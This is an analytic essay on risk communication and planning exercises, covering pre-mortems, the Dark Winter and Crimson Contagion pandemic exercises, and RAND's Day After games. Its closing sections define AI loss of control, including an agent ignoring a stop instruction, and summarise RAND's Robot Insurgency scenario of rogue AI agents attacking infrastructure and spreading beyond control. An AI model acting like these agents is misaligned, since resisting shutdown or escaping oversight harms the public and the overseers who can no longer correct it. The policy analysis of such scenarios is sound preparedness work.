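A planner can also make a small risk more noticeable without telling a story, by giving its probability over a longer period. In 1978 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein applied this idea to seat belts, which most American drivers did not wear. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about 1 in 3.5 million per car trip, and the chance of a disabling injury at about 1 in 100,000. A driver who thinks about one trip at a time can reasonably feel that a belt is not worth the trouble. But over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

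People who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable towards seat belts than people who considered a single trip. The researchers measured only attitudes, so they could not say whether drivers would wear the belts. Slovic later became pessimistic about persuasion, and in 1985 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that only new laws would increase seat-belt use.

Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther, who study decisions about risk, recommend the same approach for natural disasters in *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017). They think people often treat a probability below some threshold as zero. A homeowner who hears that the chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each year may ignore it, but may pay attention if the same risk is described as a chance of more than 1 in 5 over 25 years.

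In six experiments published in 2020, Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Kunreuther found that participants, whose insurance choices affected their pay, bought more protection when the stated probability of a loss covered a longer period. The effect lasted when participants decided repeatedly and saw the results each time, which matters because homeowners go through many years without a flood. But when the stated period was very long, participants became less sensitive to the size of the probability.

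Stating an annual risk over a longer period is much less likely to mislead people than a vivid scenario, because anyone can convert one figure into the other. It can still mislead them if the period is irrelevant to the decision. A 1% annual risk becomes a 95% risk over 300 years, which would alarm a homeowner but isn't the risk she faces over her 25-year mortgage. The method also requires an agreed annual probability, which is often available for floods but not for nuclear war.

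### The pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the pre-mortem, in which a group assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The method doesn't require a probability estimate. Klein designed it partly for people who have doubts about a plan but keep quiet. McDermott (2023) described a 2022 class in which Klein demonstrated this problem before teaching the method. Klein asked participants for comments on the day's agenda, and nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed that some of the items were in an odd order.

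The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a US training sheet based on Klein's 2003 book, allows about an hour for the exercise. Everyone first becomes familiar with the plan. The leader then pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has been a complete and embarrassing disaster, but that the ball does not show why. According to Collins's *The premortem*, each person next writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally leave out to be polite. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns adding theirs until the group has recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan, and the group returns to the list as the project goes on.

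This procedure could help in several ways. People write alone before they hear their colleagues, so the first speaker cannot steer the others. The manager admits a weakness before anyone else has to. Because the leader has announced that the plan failed and asked why, people can explain the failure without seeming disloyal. In one of Klein's examples, a participant who had hardly spoken pointed out that software for planning air campaigns would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

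Advocates of the pre-mortem often cite an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. In it, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might happen. Collins points out that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein nevertheless described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

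In a pre-mortem, people look back from an imagined future and treat the failure as certain, whereas in an ordinary discussion of risks they do neither. People also often credit the result to looking back, or "prospective hindsight", but separating the effects of the two changes takes four versions of the question, one for each combination of time and certainty.

| | Failure is possible | Failure is certain |
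|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | The plan may fail next year. Why might it? | The plan will fail next year. Why will it? |
| Looking back | A year has passed and the plan may have failed. Why might it have? | A year has passed and the plan has failed. Why did it? |

An ordinary review asks why a plan might fail, while a pre-mortem asks why it did fail, as if looking back from the future. The pre-mortem therefore makes the failure certain and also places it in the past, so if people give more reasons in a pre-mortem, we can't tell which change helped. Mitchell and colleagues varied the two separately and found that certainty made the difference, while looking back added little or nothing. People who think a failure is only possible can stop after a reason or two and conclude that it probably won't happen, but people who treat it as certain still have to explain it. A leader who dislikes pretending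 to look back from the future could therefore probably just say, "Assume this will fail."

In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how a pre-mortem affects confidence by having 178 university students assess a plan for locking down a campus during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that the pre-mortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been too confident, which the experiment could not establish because nobody tried the plan.

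Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared imagining failure (a pre-mortem) with imagining success. Their 53 students evaluated a plan for dealing with a security breach in a university's email system, and only those who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than a control group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem in groups rather than alone made no significant difference, but an experiment that small would probably have detected only a large one.

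The best evidence that a pre-mortem finds real dangers comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff with 101 experienced managers and engineers. According to Collins, they worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes and used either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. The plan came from a real project, so a panel of senior academics could check the teams' lists against serious problems the original planners had missed. The panel did not know which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more of these problems, and more risks the panel considered both creative and plausible. The main weakness is that there were only about 17 to 25 teams, all working on one plan.

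*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports less encouraging results. In three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people in total, participants predicted basketball or American football results, set health goals or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed reasons. They became less confident than people who imagined success, but they blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These participants worked alone, though, and had no manager whose job was to change the plan afterwards. A leader using this exercise with a group could ask for at least one cause that the group can prevent.

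Governments face an additional difficulty, because a list of reasons why a policy will fail is useful to its opponents. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the pre-mortem for national security strategy, but warn that the results, or even the fact that officials held one, might leak to Congress or the press. They also warn that participants might use it to water down a plan, or to delay it in a hopeless attempt to remove every risk. They held their own pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and "without a written record". This probably makes officials more candid, but outsiders then have almost no way to find out whether the exercise changed a decision. A group at Harvard has since used the method to examine how the development of AI could go wrong.

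### Worry and action

Recent experiments on AI have mostly measured concern. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. But reading a headline is a much weaker treatment than spending a day in an exercise, and people can express concern in a survey without having to act on it.

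People who have already thought carefully about a danger seem much harder to persuade. In a project reported in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median estimate was still about 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants debated arguments rather than imagining a scenario, so the project does not contradict Carroll, but it suggests that an effect on students with no settled opinion may not carry over to experts who have one.

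Frightening people is often not enough to make them act. In a 1965 experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave students booklets about tetanus. The more frightening version made students more worried and more favourable towards vaccination, but it did not get more of them vaccinated than the milder one. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked on it and were asked to plan when to go. About 28% of them got the injection, compared with about 3% of the others. Final-year students presumably already knew where the health centre was, so it was probably the planning that helped.

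Real disasters prompt people to act, but not for long. Kitzmann and Mistele cite Kunreuther's finding that Californians buy more insurance and secure their boilers after a serious earthquake, then lose interest as the memory fades. They also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that managers prepared for floods as large as the worst recent one and no larger. Someone who relies on memory will worry too much just after a disaster and too little a few years later.

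The most promising experiment combined an imagined disaster with accurate figures. The MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a study of 735 people by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some participants first imagined a situation in which they might spread the virus. Everyone then estimated the chance that at least one person at a local gathering was infected, and saw the correct figure for their area. People who had underestimated the risk became less willing to do risky things, and the correction had more effect on those who had imagined the situation beforehand. The change was still there one to three weeks later.

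Sinclair's team could tell participants the right answer because local authorities were counting infections every day. No such count exists for nuclear war or advanced AI, so people who run exercises on those risks cannot correct participants who come away too frightened or not frightened enough. The team also measured what people said they were willing to do but did not check whether they did it.

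## Pandemic exercises and what governments did afterwards

Two American exercises had very different results. Dark Winter, in June 2001, simulated a terrorist attack with smallpox. Within about three years the United States had 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine and had started vaccinating health workers, but no such attack has happened. Crimson Contagion, in 2019, simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. When the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19, about three months after the draft report on the exercise, the government had fixed few of the problems the report described.

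### Dark Winter

Nobody had attacked the United States with smallpox, so experts who worried about it had no past case to show officials. Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, describes the Dark Winter exercise as part of their effort to convince the government that the threat was serious. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies and three other organisations held it at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, most players were former senior officials. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists questioned Nunn at a simulated press conference.

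*Dark Winter* (2001), a script by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, consists of three National Security Council meetings set in December 2002. The players, who expected to discuss Iraqi troops near Kuwait, learned that doctors had confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City. Smallpox kills about 30% of people who catch it, and there was no treatment. The disease had disappeared from nature in the late 1970s, and the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so about 80% of Americans could catch it.

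| Date in the scenario | Smallpox cases | Deaths | Vaccine left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 20 confirmed | Not given | About 12 million doses |
| 15 December | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million doses |
| 22 December | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000 | None |
| 6 February (projected) | 3 million | 1 million | New production only just beginning |

Keating wanted to promise vaccine to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours. In the script, the armed forces receive 1.75 million doses and the affected states 9 million, largely because of political pressure to vaccinate beyond the patients' contacts. Hospital staff stay home, and Texas closes its border with Oklahoma. When the players discussed isolating whole areas, Keating said governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies", according to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled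 national response*.

The organisers reported that vaccine was in short supply, hospitals had no spare capacity, and federal, state and local authorities did not work well together.

### The disputed rate of spread

The projection of a million deaths assumed that cases would grow tenfold every 17 days. J. Michael Lane, who had run the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), objected to this in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*. He said patients had rarely infected more than two or three people. They became contagious only once they had symptoms, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds. He also thought it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate them effectively.

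The historical evidence mostly supports a figure lower than ten. Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox*, reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. In the median outbreak, each initial case infected two people, and the range was 0 to 38. But many people in those outbreaks were already immune, which would not have been true in 2002. Gani and Leach, cited in CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*, criticised the lowest figures for ignoring this immunity and estimated four to six infections per case. They thought estimates of 10 to 20 came from unusual outbreaks. In one, 19 people fell ill after a German hospital admitted a single patient with a cough in 1970.

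The rate of spread affects whether the existing vaccine would have been enough. The table below starts with the script's 3,000 cases in mid-December and follows the outbreak for three more generations of infection, using the script's figure of 100 contacts per case.

| People each case infects | New cases in the last generation | Doses needed to vaccinate every contact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24,000 | 4.5 million |
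| 5 | 375,000 | 47 million |
| 10 | 3 million | 333 million |

If each case caused two more infections, 12 million doses would be plenty, provided health workers found the contacts in time. If each caused five, the country would need about four times its stock. The organisers called their projection "highly speculative". A pessimistic assumption is reasonable in an exercise meant to find weaknesses, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many people to vaccinate before an attack.

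### From the exercise to the vaccine stockpile

Dark Winter had little effect at first. Nunn told a House committee in July 2001 that the country's lack of preparation was a real emergency. But few people heard about the exercise that summer, and most who did were not very alarmed, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school that one of the organisers, Tara O'Toole, later joined.

This changed after the attacks of 11 September, when Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism* reported that Randall Larsen, another of the organisers, told an audience he had carried a vial of harmless powder, chemically almost identical to weaponised anthrax, into a White House meeting with Cheney without any guard questioning him. On 25 October, a Senate subcommittee watched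 a presentation of the exercise while anthrax letters were disrupting the Senate's own offices. Two senators had decided before 11 September to hold the hearing, according to its record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002).

Pitt Med's report that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of Cheney's briefing gives the exercise too much credit, because the government had decided to rebuild its stock before the exercise took place. The script from June 2001 already lists a CDC contract for 40 million doses, with the first deliveries due in 2004. By late November, after the attacks, the government had increased that order to 54 million doses, brought delivery forward to 2002, and agreed to spend a further $428 million on vaccine. In PBS (2001), the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, connected the purchase with discussion of smallpox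 since 11 September.

The attacks explain the timing much better than Dark Winter does. The exercise probably played a smaller part by giving frightened officials a detailed account of one danger and an obvious thing to buy.

### The vaccination campaign of 2003

Stockpiling smallpox vaccine costs money, but vaccinating people before an attack also risks harming them, because the vaccine contains a live virus that occasionally causes serious illness. In June 2002 the government's immunisation advisers favoured vaccinating only people who would respond to the first cases, and their chairman suggested up to 20,000. In October the advisers raised the number to 500,000, after newspapers had reported that the White House was considering the same number. The chairman called it a "back-of-the-envelope" figure, reached by multiplying about 5,100 hospitals by 100 staff each.

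President Bush announced a smallpox vaccination campaign on 13 December 2002. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) describes its three phases. About 500,000 health workers would receive the vaccine within 30 days, followed by up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and finally any member of the public who insisted on it.

It is unclear how much Dark Winter contributed to this decision. Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination because he doubted that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough once an outbreak had started, a fear the exercise had dramatised. But the Institute of Medicine's *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness* puts more weight on the attacks of 2001 and the approaching war with Iraq, which officials suspected of holding smallpox virus. At least one person connected with the exercise, D. A. Henderson, opposed widespread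 vaccination on safety grounds. He had founded the Johns Hopkins centre and led the worldwide eradication of smallpox.

Vaccination began on 24 January 2003. After ten weeks, it had reached about 6% of the target, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had taken part, less than 8% of the number planned for the first month.

Many health workers took the danger seriously at first. In two surveys in late 2002, 61% and 73% of them said they would accept the vaccine. But the government kept repeating that it knew of no imminent attack and never explained why vaccination was urgent. One doctor complained that it was no longer enough for a president to say "I'm worried about this; trust me". In late March 2003, three people died of heart attacks after vaccination. Researchers later found no evidence that the vaccine had made heart attacks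 more likely, though it did seem to cause inflammation of the heart. By the end of April, the number of volunteers had fallen from several thousand to a few hundred a week. The armed forces could order people to take the vaccine, and GAO reports that they had vaccinated more than 500,000 by October.

Wack found at Shell that convincing top executives did not convince the managers who had to change their plans. The campaign failed for a similar reason. Cheney had seen the tapes and received private briefings, but nurses had only the president's assurance that the danger was real.

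### What the campaign cost

In a survey of local health agencies in March 2003, 79% reported that work on smallpox had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* also describes agencies that delayed childhood immunisations, cancelled family planning clinics and cut services for mothers and children. One county had to deal with an outbreak of tuberculosis while the campaign and budget cuts strained its resources.

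Whether the vaccinations were worth the harm they could cause depends on the probability of an attack. A briefing in Dark Winter suggested that as many as 1 in 5,000 people might have a serious reaction to the vaccine. At that rate, vaccinating 500,000 health workers would seriously harm 100 of them. If having them vaccinated would prevent 10,000 equally serious cases of smallpox in an attack (an invented figure), the first phase would prevent more harm than it caused as long as the chance of an attack while the vaccine still protected them was above 1%. Vaccinating the next 9.5 million people would seriously harm 1,900, so if that prevented another 10,000 cases, the chance would have to be above 19%.

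Dark Winter could help officials imagine those 10,000 patients, but it did not estimate the probability of an attack. The chairman of the immunisation advisers said they had been told the risk was "low but not zero" and could not put a number on it. Officials might reasonably have acted on such vague information if the measure had been cheap and harmless. The stockpile came fairly close, because the vaccine still protects people who receive it three or four days after exposure. The case for the vaccination campaign was much weaker, especially for its second and third phases. CIDRAP reports that the CDC itself later said 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough.

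### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of pandemic exercises, from January to August 2019. The final exercise lasted four days. The participants were 12 states, dozens of local health departments and hospitals, and 19 federal departments and agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of influenza in China and carry it to other countries. Doctors find the first American case in Chicago. The organisers projected that 110 million Americans would fall ill, 7.7 million would need hospital treatment and 586,000 would die.

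The New York Times obtained the draft report, dated October 2019, and described it in March 2020, when much of the country was closing down. By then, several of the problems found in the exercise were also occurring in the response to the real pandemic.

| Problem in the exercise | Early 2020 |
|---|---|
| Agencies disagreed about who was in charge | The health department led the response at first, and FEMA took over in mid-March |
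| The country lacked masks and ventilators and could not make them quickly | The national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require in a year |
| States did not know what equipment was available or how to request it | States bid against one another, and against the federal government, for supplies |
| Cities and states made different decisions about closing schools | Schools closed at different times, with no common national rule |

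The scale was also roughly right. More than 600,000 Americans had died of Covid-19 by mid-June 2021, and the total later passed one million.

The exercise was less useful for the start of the outbreak. In February 2020 the CDC sent out faulty test kits, and for several weeks few Americans could get a test. A shortage of tests was not among the main problems the newspaper reported from the exercise, which simulated influenza, a disease laboratories test for routinely. A government that had fixed every problem in the table would still have lacked the tests to know where the virus was spreading in February.

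### Why the warning changed little

The people who ran Crimson Contagion were already convinced of the danger, since preparing for pandemics was their job. They needed money, legal authority and equipment, most of which other people controlled. Overlapping laws left agencies unsure who was in charge, and only Congress could rewrite them. Officials spent four days arguing about this, but agreeing that it was a problem could not change their powers.

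The budget calendar made a quick response unlikely. In October 2019 federal agencies were already preparing their requests for the financial year starting in October 2020. Even if the health department had immediately requested money to address every finding, and Congress had approved it all, the money would normally have arrived about nine months after the virus. Emergency funding is faster, but Congress seldom votes for it before an emergency. The smallpox vaccine was an exception because the attacks of 2001 had already created one.

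However, the government had known about some of the gaps for much longer than three months. It had given out about 85 million high-grade masks from the stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* notes that the health department's review of 2009 listed the stockpile's protective equipment as a success. The White House set up an office for pandemics after the 2014 Ebola outbreak, but merged it into another office in 2018.

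For most of the decade before Covid-19, the US Strategic National Stockpile spent nearly half its annual budget on anthrax vaccine, according to a 2021 investigation by The New York Times. The threat was real, since letters containing anthrax had killed five people in 2001. But this spending left less money for masks, which would help against many diseases.

This makes Dark Winter look less like a success. The government bought the vaccine, which it could do by signing contracts with a few companies. But the organisers had also warned about divided authority, and players in Crimson Contagion ran into much the same confusion 18 years later. After both exercises, the problems that required several institutions to change were the hardest to fix.

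Crimson Contagion may have had some effect. The White House pointed to an order President Trump signed in September 2019 to encourage faster ways of making influenza vaccines. The order was sensible, but it did not provide masks for the following spring. As with the Sigma games on Vietnam, showing that officials received a warning is easier than establishing what they would have done without it.

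### Whether governments act on what exercises find

Reviews since Covid-19 have found that governments often fail to carry out all the recommendations from their exercises. The best evidence comes from Britain, where about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, an influenza exercise, in October 2016. It produced 22 detailed lessons, and the government had not finished acting on most of them when Covid-19 arrived. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in 2021 that ministers had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Officials still believed a pandemic could happen, but they had a set date for leaving the European Union.

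In January 2022, the US Government Accountability Office added the health department's leadership of emergencies to its list of high-risk government activities. It said it had found the same kinds of weaknesses, including unclear roles, for more than a decade.

These reviews cover only a few exercises, mostly ones that people remember because a pandemic followed. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, still lists whether governments followed up on pandemic exercises as a question for study. A government that runs 50 exercises and gets 20 recommendations from each will have 1,000 in total, too many to act on, and most will concern disasters that do not happen soon. Leaving some undone may be sensible, but officials should decide this openly instead of letting a draft report go out of date.

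Carrying out the recommendations would not always have been enough. The same research agenda suggests that exercises in many countries concentrated on influenza and may have left officials less ready for other viruses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also found in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A small British exercise in 2016 on MERS, a coronavirus, had raised the need for contact tracing and quarantine, but it had little effect on the country's main plans.

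An exercise has to use a particular disease, which will usually differ from the one that causes the next real outbreak. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking which recommendations would also help in other scenarios. Spare hospital staff, masks and clear authority would be useful against influenza, a coronavirus or the AI-designed virus in one of RAND's recent exercises, whereas a vaccine protects only against the disease it was made for and its close relatives.

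To make neglect more visible, the inquiry also proposed that the government publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The plan would name who is responsible for each step. Publication would not fund the work, but it would let Parliament and the press ask about unfinished tasks before a disaster. By contrast, Americans learned of the gaps that the Crimson Contagion exercise had found when their hospitals were already running out of masks.

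## "Day After" exercises, from nuclear attack to artificial general intelligence

In the early 1990s, RAND developed the Day After exercise, in which players first deal with a disaster, then return to the present and decide what the government should do now to prevent it or limit the damage. In Crimson Contagion, by contrast, officials practised responding to a pandemic, and the recommendations for doing better came later, in a draft report. RAND used Day After exercises for nuclear proliferation and cyberattacks, and in 2025 it began using them for advanced AI.

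### The nuclear exercises

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, several new countries had nuclear weapons on their territory. The Air Force paid RAND to study how the United States should respond to the spread of such weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises, each with its own scenario. In the first, Moscow lost control of the Soviet arsenal. In the second, a nuclear-armed country challenged the United States in the Middle East. The third involved a nuclear attack on South Korea, and the fourth a nuclear war between two states in South Asia.

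Groups of 6 to 12 people acted as the president's advisers and wrote him a memo at each of three steps. On "the day of", an event such as a country's threat to use a bomb upset the nuclear status quo. On "the day after", somebody had used one. The group then went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and recommended policies to make the crisis less likely or less destructive. For example, a group that had struggled to move troops through a bombed Korean port might recommend that American forces learn to fight from farther away.

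Players in a "Day After" exercise can advise on an attack without agreeing that one is likely, so the format avoids the argument about probability. Like a pre-mortem, it assumes the disaster will happen. But the players also have to make decisions during the disaster, so they can discover what they lack before anyone asks them what to prepare.

The RAND team considered several other methods. A review of published work would have covered only the experts who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. Percentages from a questionnaire would have looked more precise than they were. The team also rejected two-sided games like those of the Cold War because each game might have gone differently, making the players' advice hard to compare. In a Day After exercise, the designers decide in advance what happens at each step. This makes the groups easier to compare, but players cannot learn from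 the consequences of a bad decision if the next step is the same whatever they choose.

The players disagreed more about whether to get involved at all than about whether to use nuclear weapons. In the Soviet and South Asian scenarios, most reluctantly preferred to stay out because they saw no vital American interest at immediate risk. In the Middle Eastern and Korean scenarios, the dominant view was in favour of military action, preferably with conventional weapons. Most players also thought that plans based on the build-up before the 1991 Gulf War would be seriously deficient against an enemy with even a small nuclear arsenal. This was a useful finding about a gap in American plans, much like the one Albert Wohlstetter's team had found at the bomber bases.

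The exercises involved 239 people, including 39 from RAND, 32 from Air Force headquarters, 20 from Congress and 5 journalists. They filled 345 places, so many came more than once. Millot and colleagues picked them to cover a wide range of opinion in Washington. They did not claim that the results were statistically representative, only that they had found the main schools of thought that would dominate the coming debate, which seems a reasonable use of so many informed people. They also told the Air Force that air power was "uniquely suited" to the missions the players had in mind. This may have been right, since aircraft can operate from far away, but the Air Force was the sponsor and would have welcomed that conclusion.

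### The cyber exercises

In January 1995 the defence secretary set up a board on information warfare, and RAND used the Day After format to help the board decide what to worry about. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, report that they ran the exercise six times by June and revised it as they went. Their short summary, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), mentions only three runs. The players were senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries.

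The scenario was set in 2000. Iran was threatening Saudi Arabia, and as the United States prepared to respond, important computer and communication systems failed at home and abroad. Foreign attackers seemed to have caused some of the failures, and American groups opposed to intervention the others. American planners were used to fighting far from home, but in this scenario the enemy could attack power supplies and banks in the United States without sending soldiers there.

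Molander and colleagues looked for agreement on how serious the threat was but found none. They noticed that players tended to view it "far more seriously the more they learned about the subject". The researchers had also come to take the threat more seriously as they came across more problems without solutions.

This remark is RAND's best evidence that a Day After exercise can overcome complacency, but it does not show that the players' judgement improved. They had spent the session thinking about a detailed story in which the attacks worked, and Carroll's experiments suggest that this alone would make such attacks seem more likely. RAND did not give a second group the same technical facts without the story. Some players had hoped that computer networks would develop good defences on their own as companies dealt with everyday attacks, and Molander and colleagues accepted that this was possible.

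The players' recommendations made sense even to someone who doubted the scenario. They wanted an office close to the president to take charge of the problem, and an immediate study of which systems were vulnerable. They also liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of systems and rules that would keep the country running during an attack, although nobody was sure how to build it.

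President Clinton set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure in July 1996 and created the post of national coordinator in 1998, steps that resemble what the players had asked for. But the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995 had already led his administration to review infrastructure vulnerabilities, so it is hard to say whether the exercises made any difference.

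### What AGI and loss of control mean

RAND's recent exercises are about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about relations between countries as AGI arrives, and defines AGI as AI that equals humans in most, if not all, domains. Other definitions require AGI to match people at every intellectual task, or emphasise how quickly it could surpass them. Two officials at the same meeting could therefore disagree about whether a system counts as AGI because they are using different definitions.

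Many of the exercises also involve loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that definitions of the term also vary. Some people use it whenever reliable oversight fails, which could include failures that already happen. Others use it only when there is no clear way to regain control, or only for AI far more capable than today's. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that ignores an instruction to stop might fit the first definition, but it would not fit the second if an engineer could still switch off the computer.

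### A Robot Insurgency session

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times in 2025, starting in the spring, and published the results that October in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The players take the roles of members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and asks them what the president should do.

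In the first half, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has affected self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The players considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent as possible attackers, and found that each called for a different response. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and thought the United States should move to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was spreading through the world's networks, they wanted to work with China immediately to contain it. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

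The choice between confronting China and cooperating with it depends on more than who seems the likeliest attacker. Suppose the president thinks there is a probability p that China is responsible. Confronting an innocent China would do harm W, and cooperating with a guilty one would do harm G. The expected harm is (1 − p)W from confronting China and pG from cooperating, so confronting it is better only if:

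p > W/(W + G)

If wrongly confronting China is as bad as failing to confront it when it is guilty, the president should confront it once its guilt is more likely than not. If wrongly confronting a nuclear power is nine times as bad as the other mistake, he should wait until he is 90% sure. Players who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about the response, because they weigh the two mistakes differently. Better evidence would help them only if it moved the probability of China's guilt across the threshold for confronting it.

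Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But when they tried to shut down the systems at risk, they did not know which systems to target or whether the government could shut them down. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was too general for deciding what to unplug. The players in 1995 had also doubted that anyone could shut down an infrastructure during a crisis, and had broadly agreed that doing so would not work as a defence.

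The second half takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

Every group now wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. War on the Rocks notes that games give players a strong bias towards action, and this may have made drastic measures more attractive. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet connections it needed to coordinate any response.

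Two groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying machines that could become dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed. They agreed only that the government should have a plan for communicating with the public. Players in all four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for discussing rogue AI. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

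Many players doubted that the United States could do much by this stage, because the agents had spread so far. Their doubt weakens one of RAND's reasons for the exercises. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI is too uncertain for governments to manage mainly through policies made in advance, and that governments will probably respond to crises as they happen. A government can follow that approach if the first crisis is small enough to survive and learn from, but if it is too late to respond effectively a week after the first attack, prevention matters much more.

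Yet RAND asked players to go back and consider prevention, the final step of the 1993 format, in only some of its AI exercises. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups did discuss building shutdown switches into machines in advance. They raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted that the government could get so many manufacturers to cooperate. A government would need to work through these difficulties before a crisis, but players have little time for them in a two-hour meeting. If 14 people share the two hours equally, each speaks for less than nine minutes, and briefings reduce that further.

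*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to prevention. It recommends, among other things, that governments and developers encourage strong safety cultures and make systems secure by design.

### The wider series

Robot Insurgency is part of RAND's Infinite Potential series. The table below covers the main published results and three related exercises that RAND's European branch held for senior officials.

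| Scenario or group of games | Games | What the players face | What concerned them most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have got there and asks for help | Whether the technical claims are true |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents attack infrastructure and spread | Who is responsible and what to shut down |
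| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | Detecting biological threats early |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits Americans' anger about AI, then attacks AI facilities | Identifying the attacker in time to respond |
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | AI disrupts the economy and society | People losing jobs faster than governments can help them |
| Loss of control | 26 | Five scenarios, including a cyber crisis and two about energy | Coping if technical control, the economy and public trust collapse |
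| Games in or about Europe | 17 | Several AI crises | What Europe would need to prepare |
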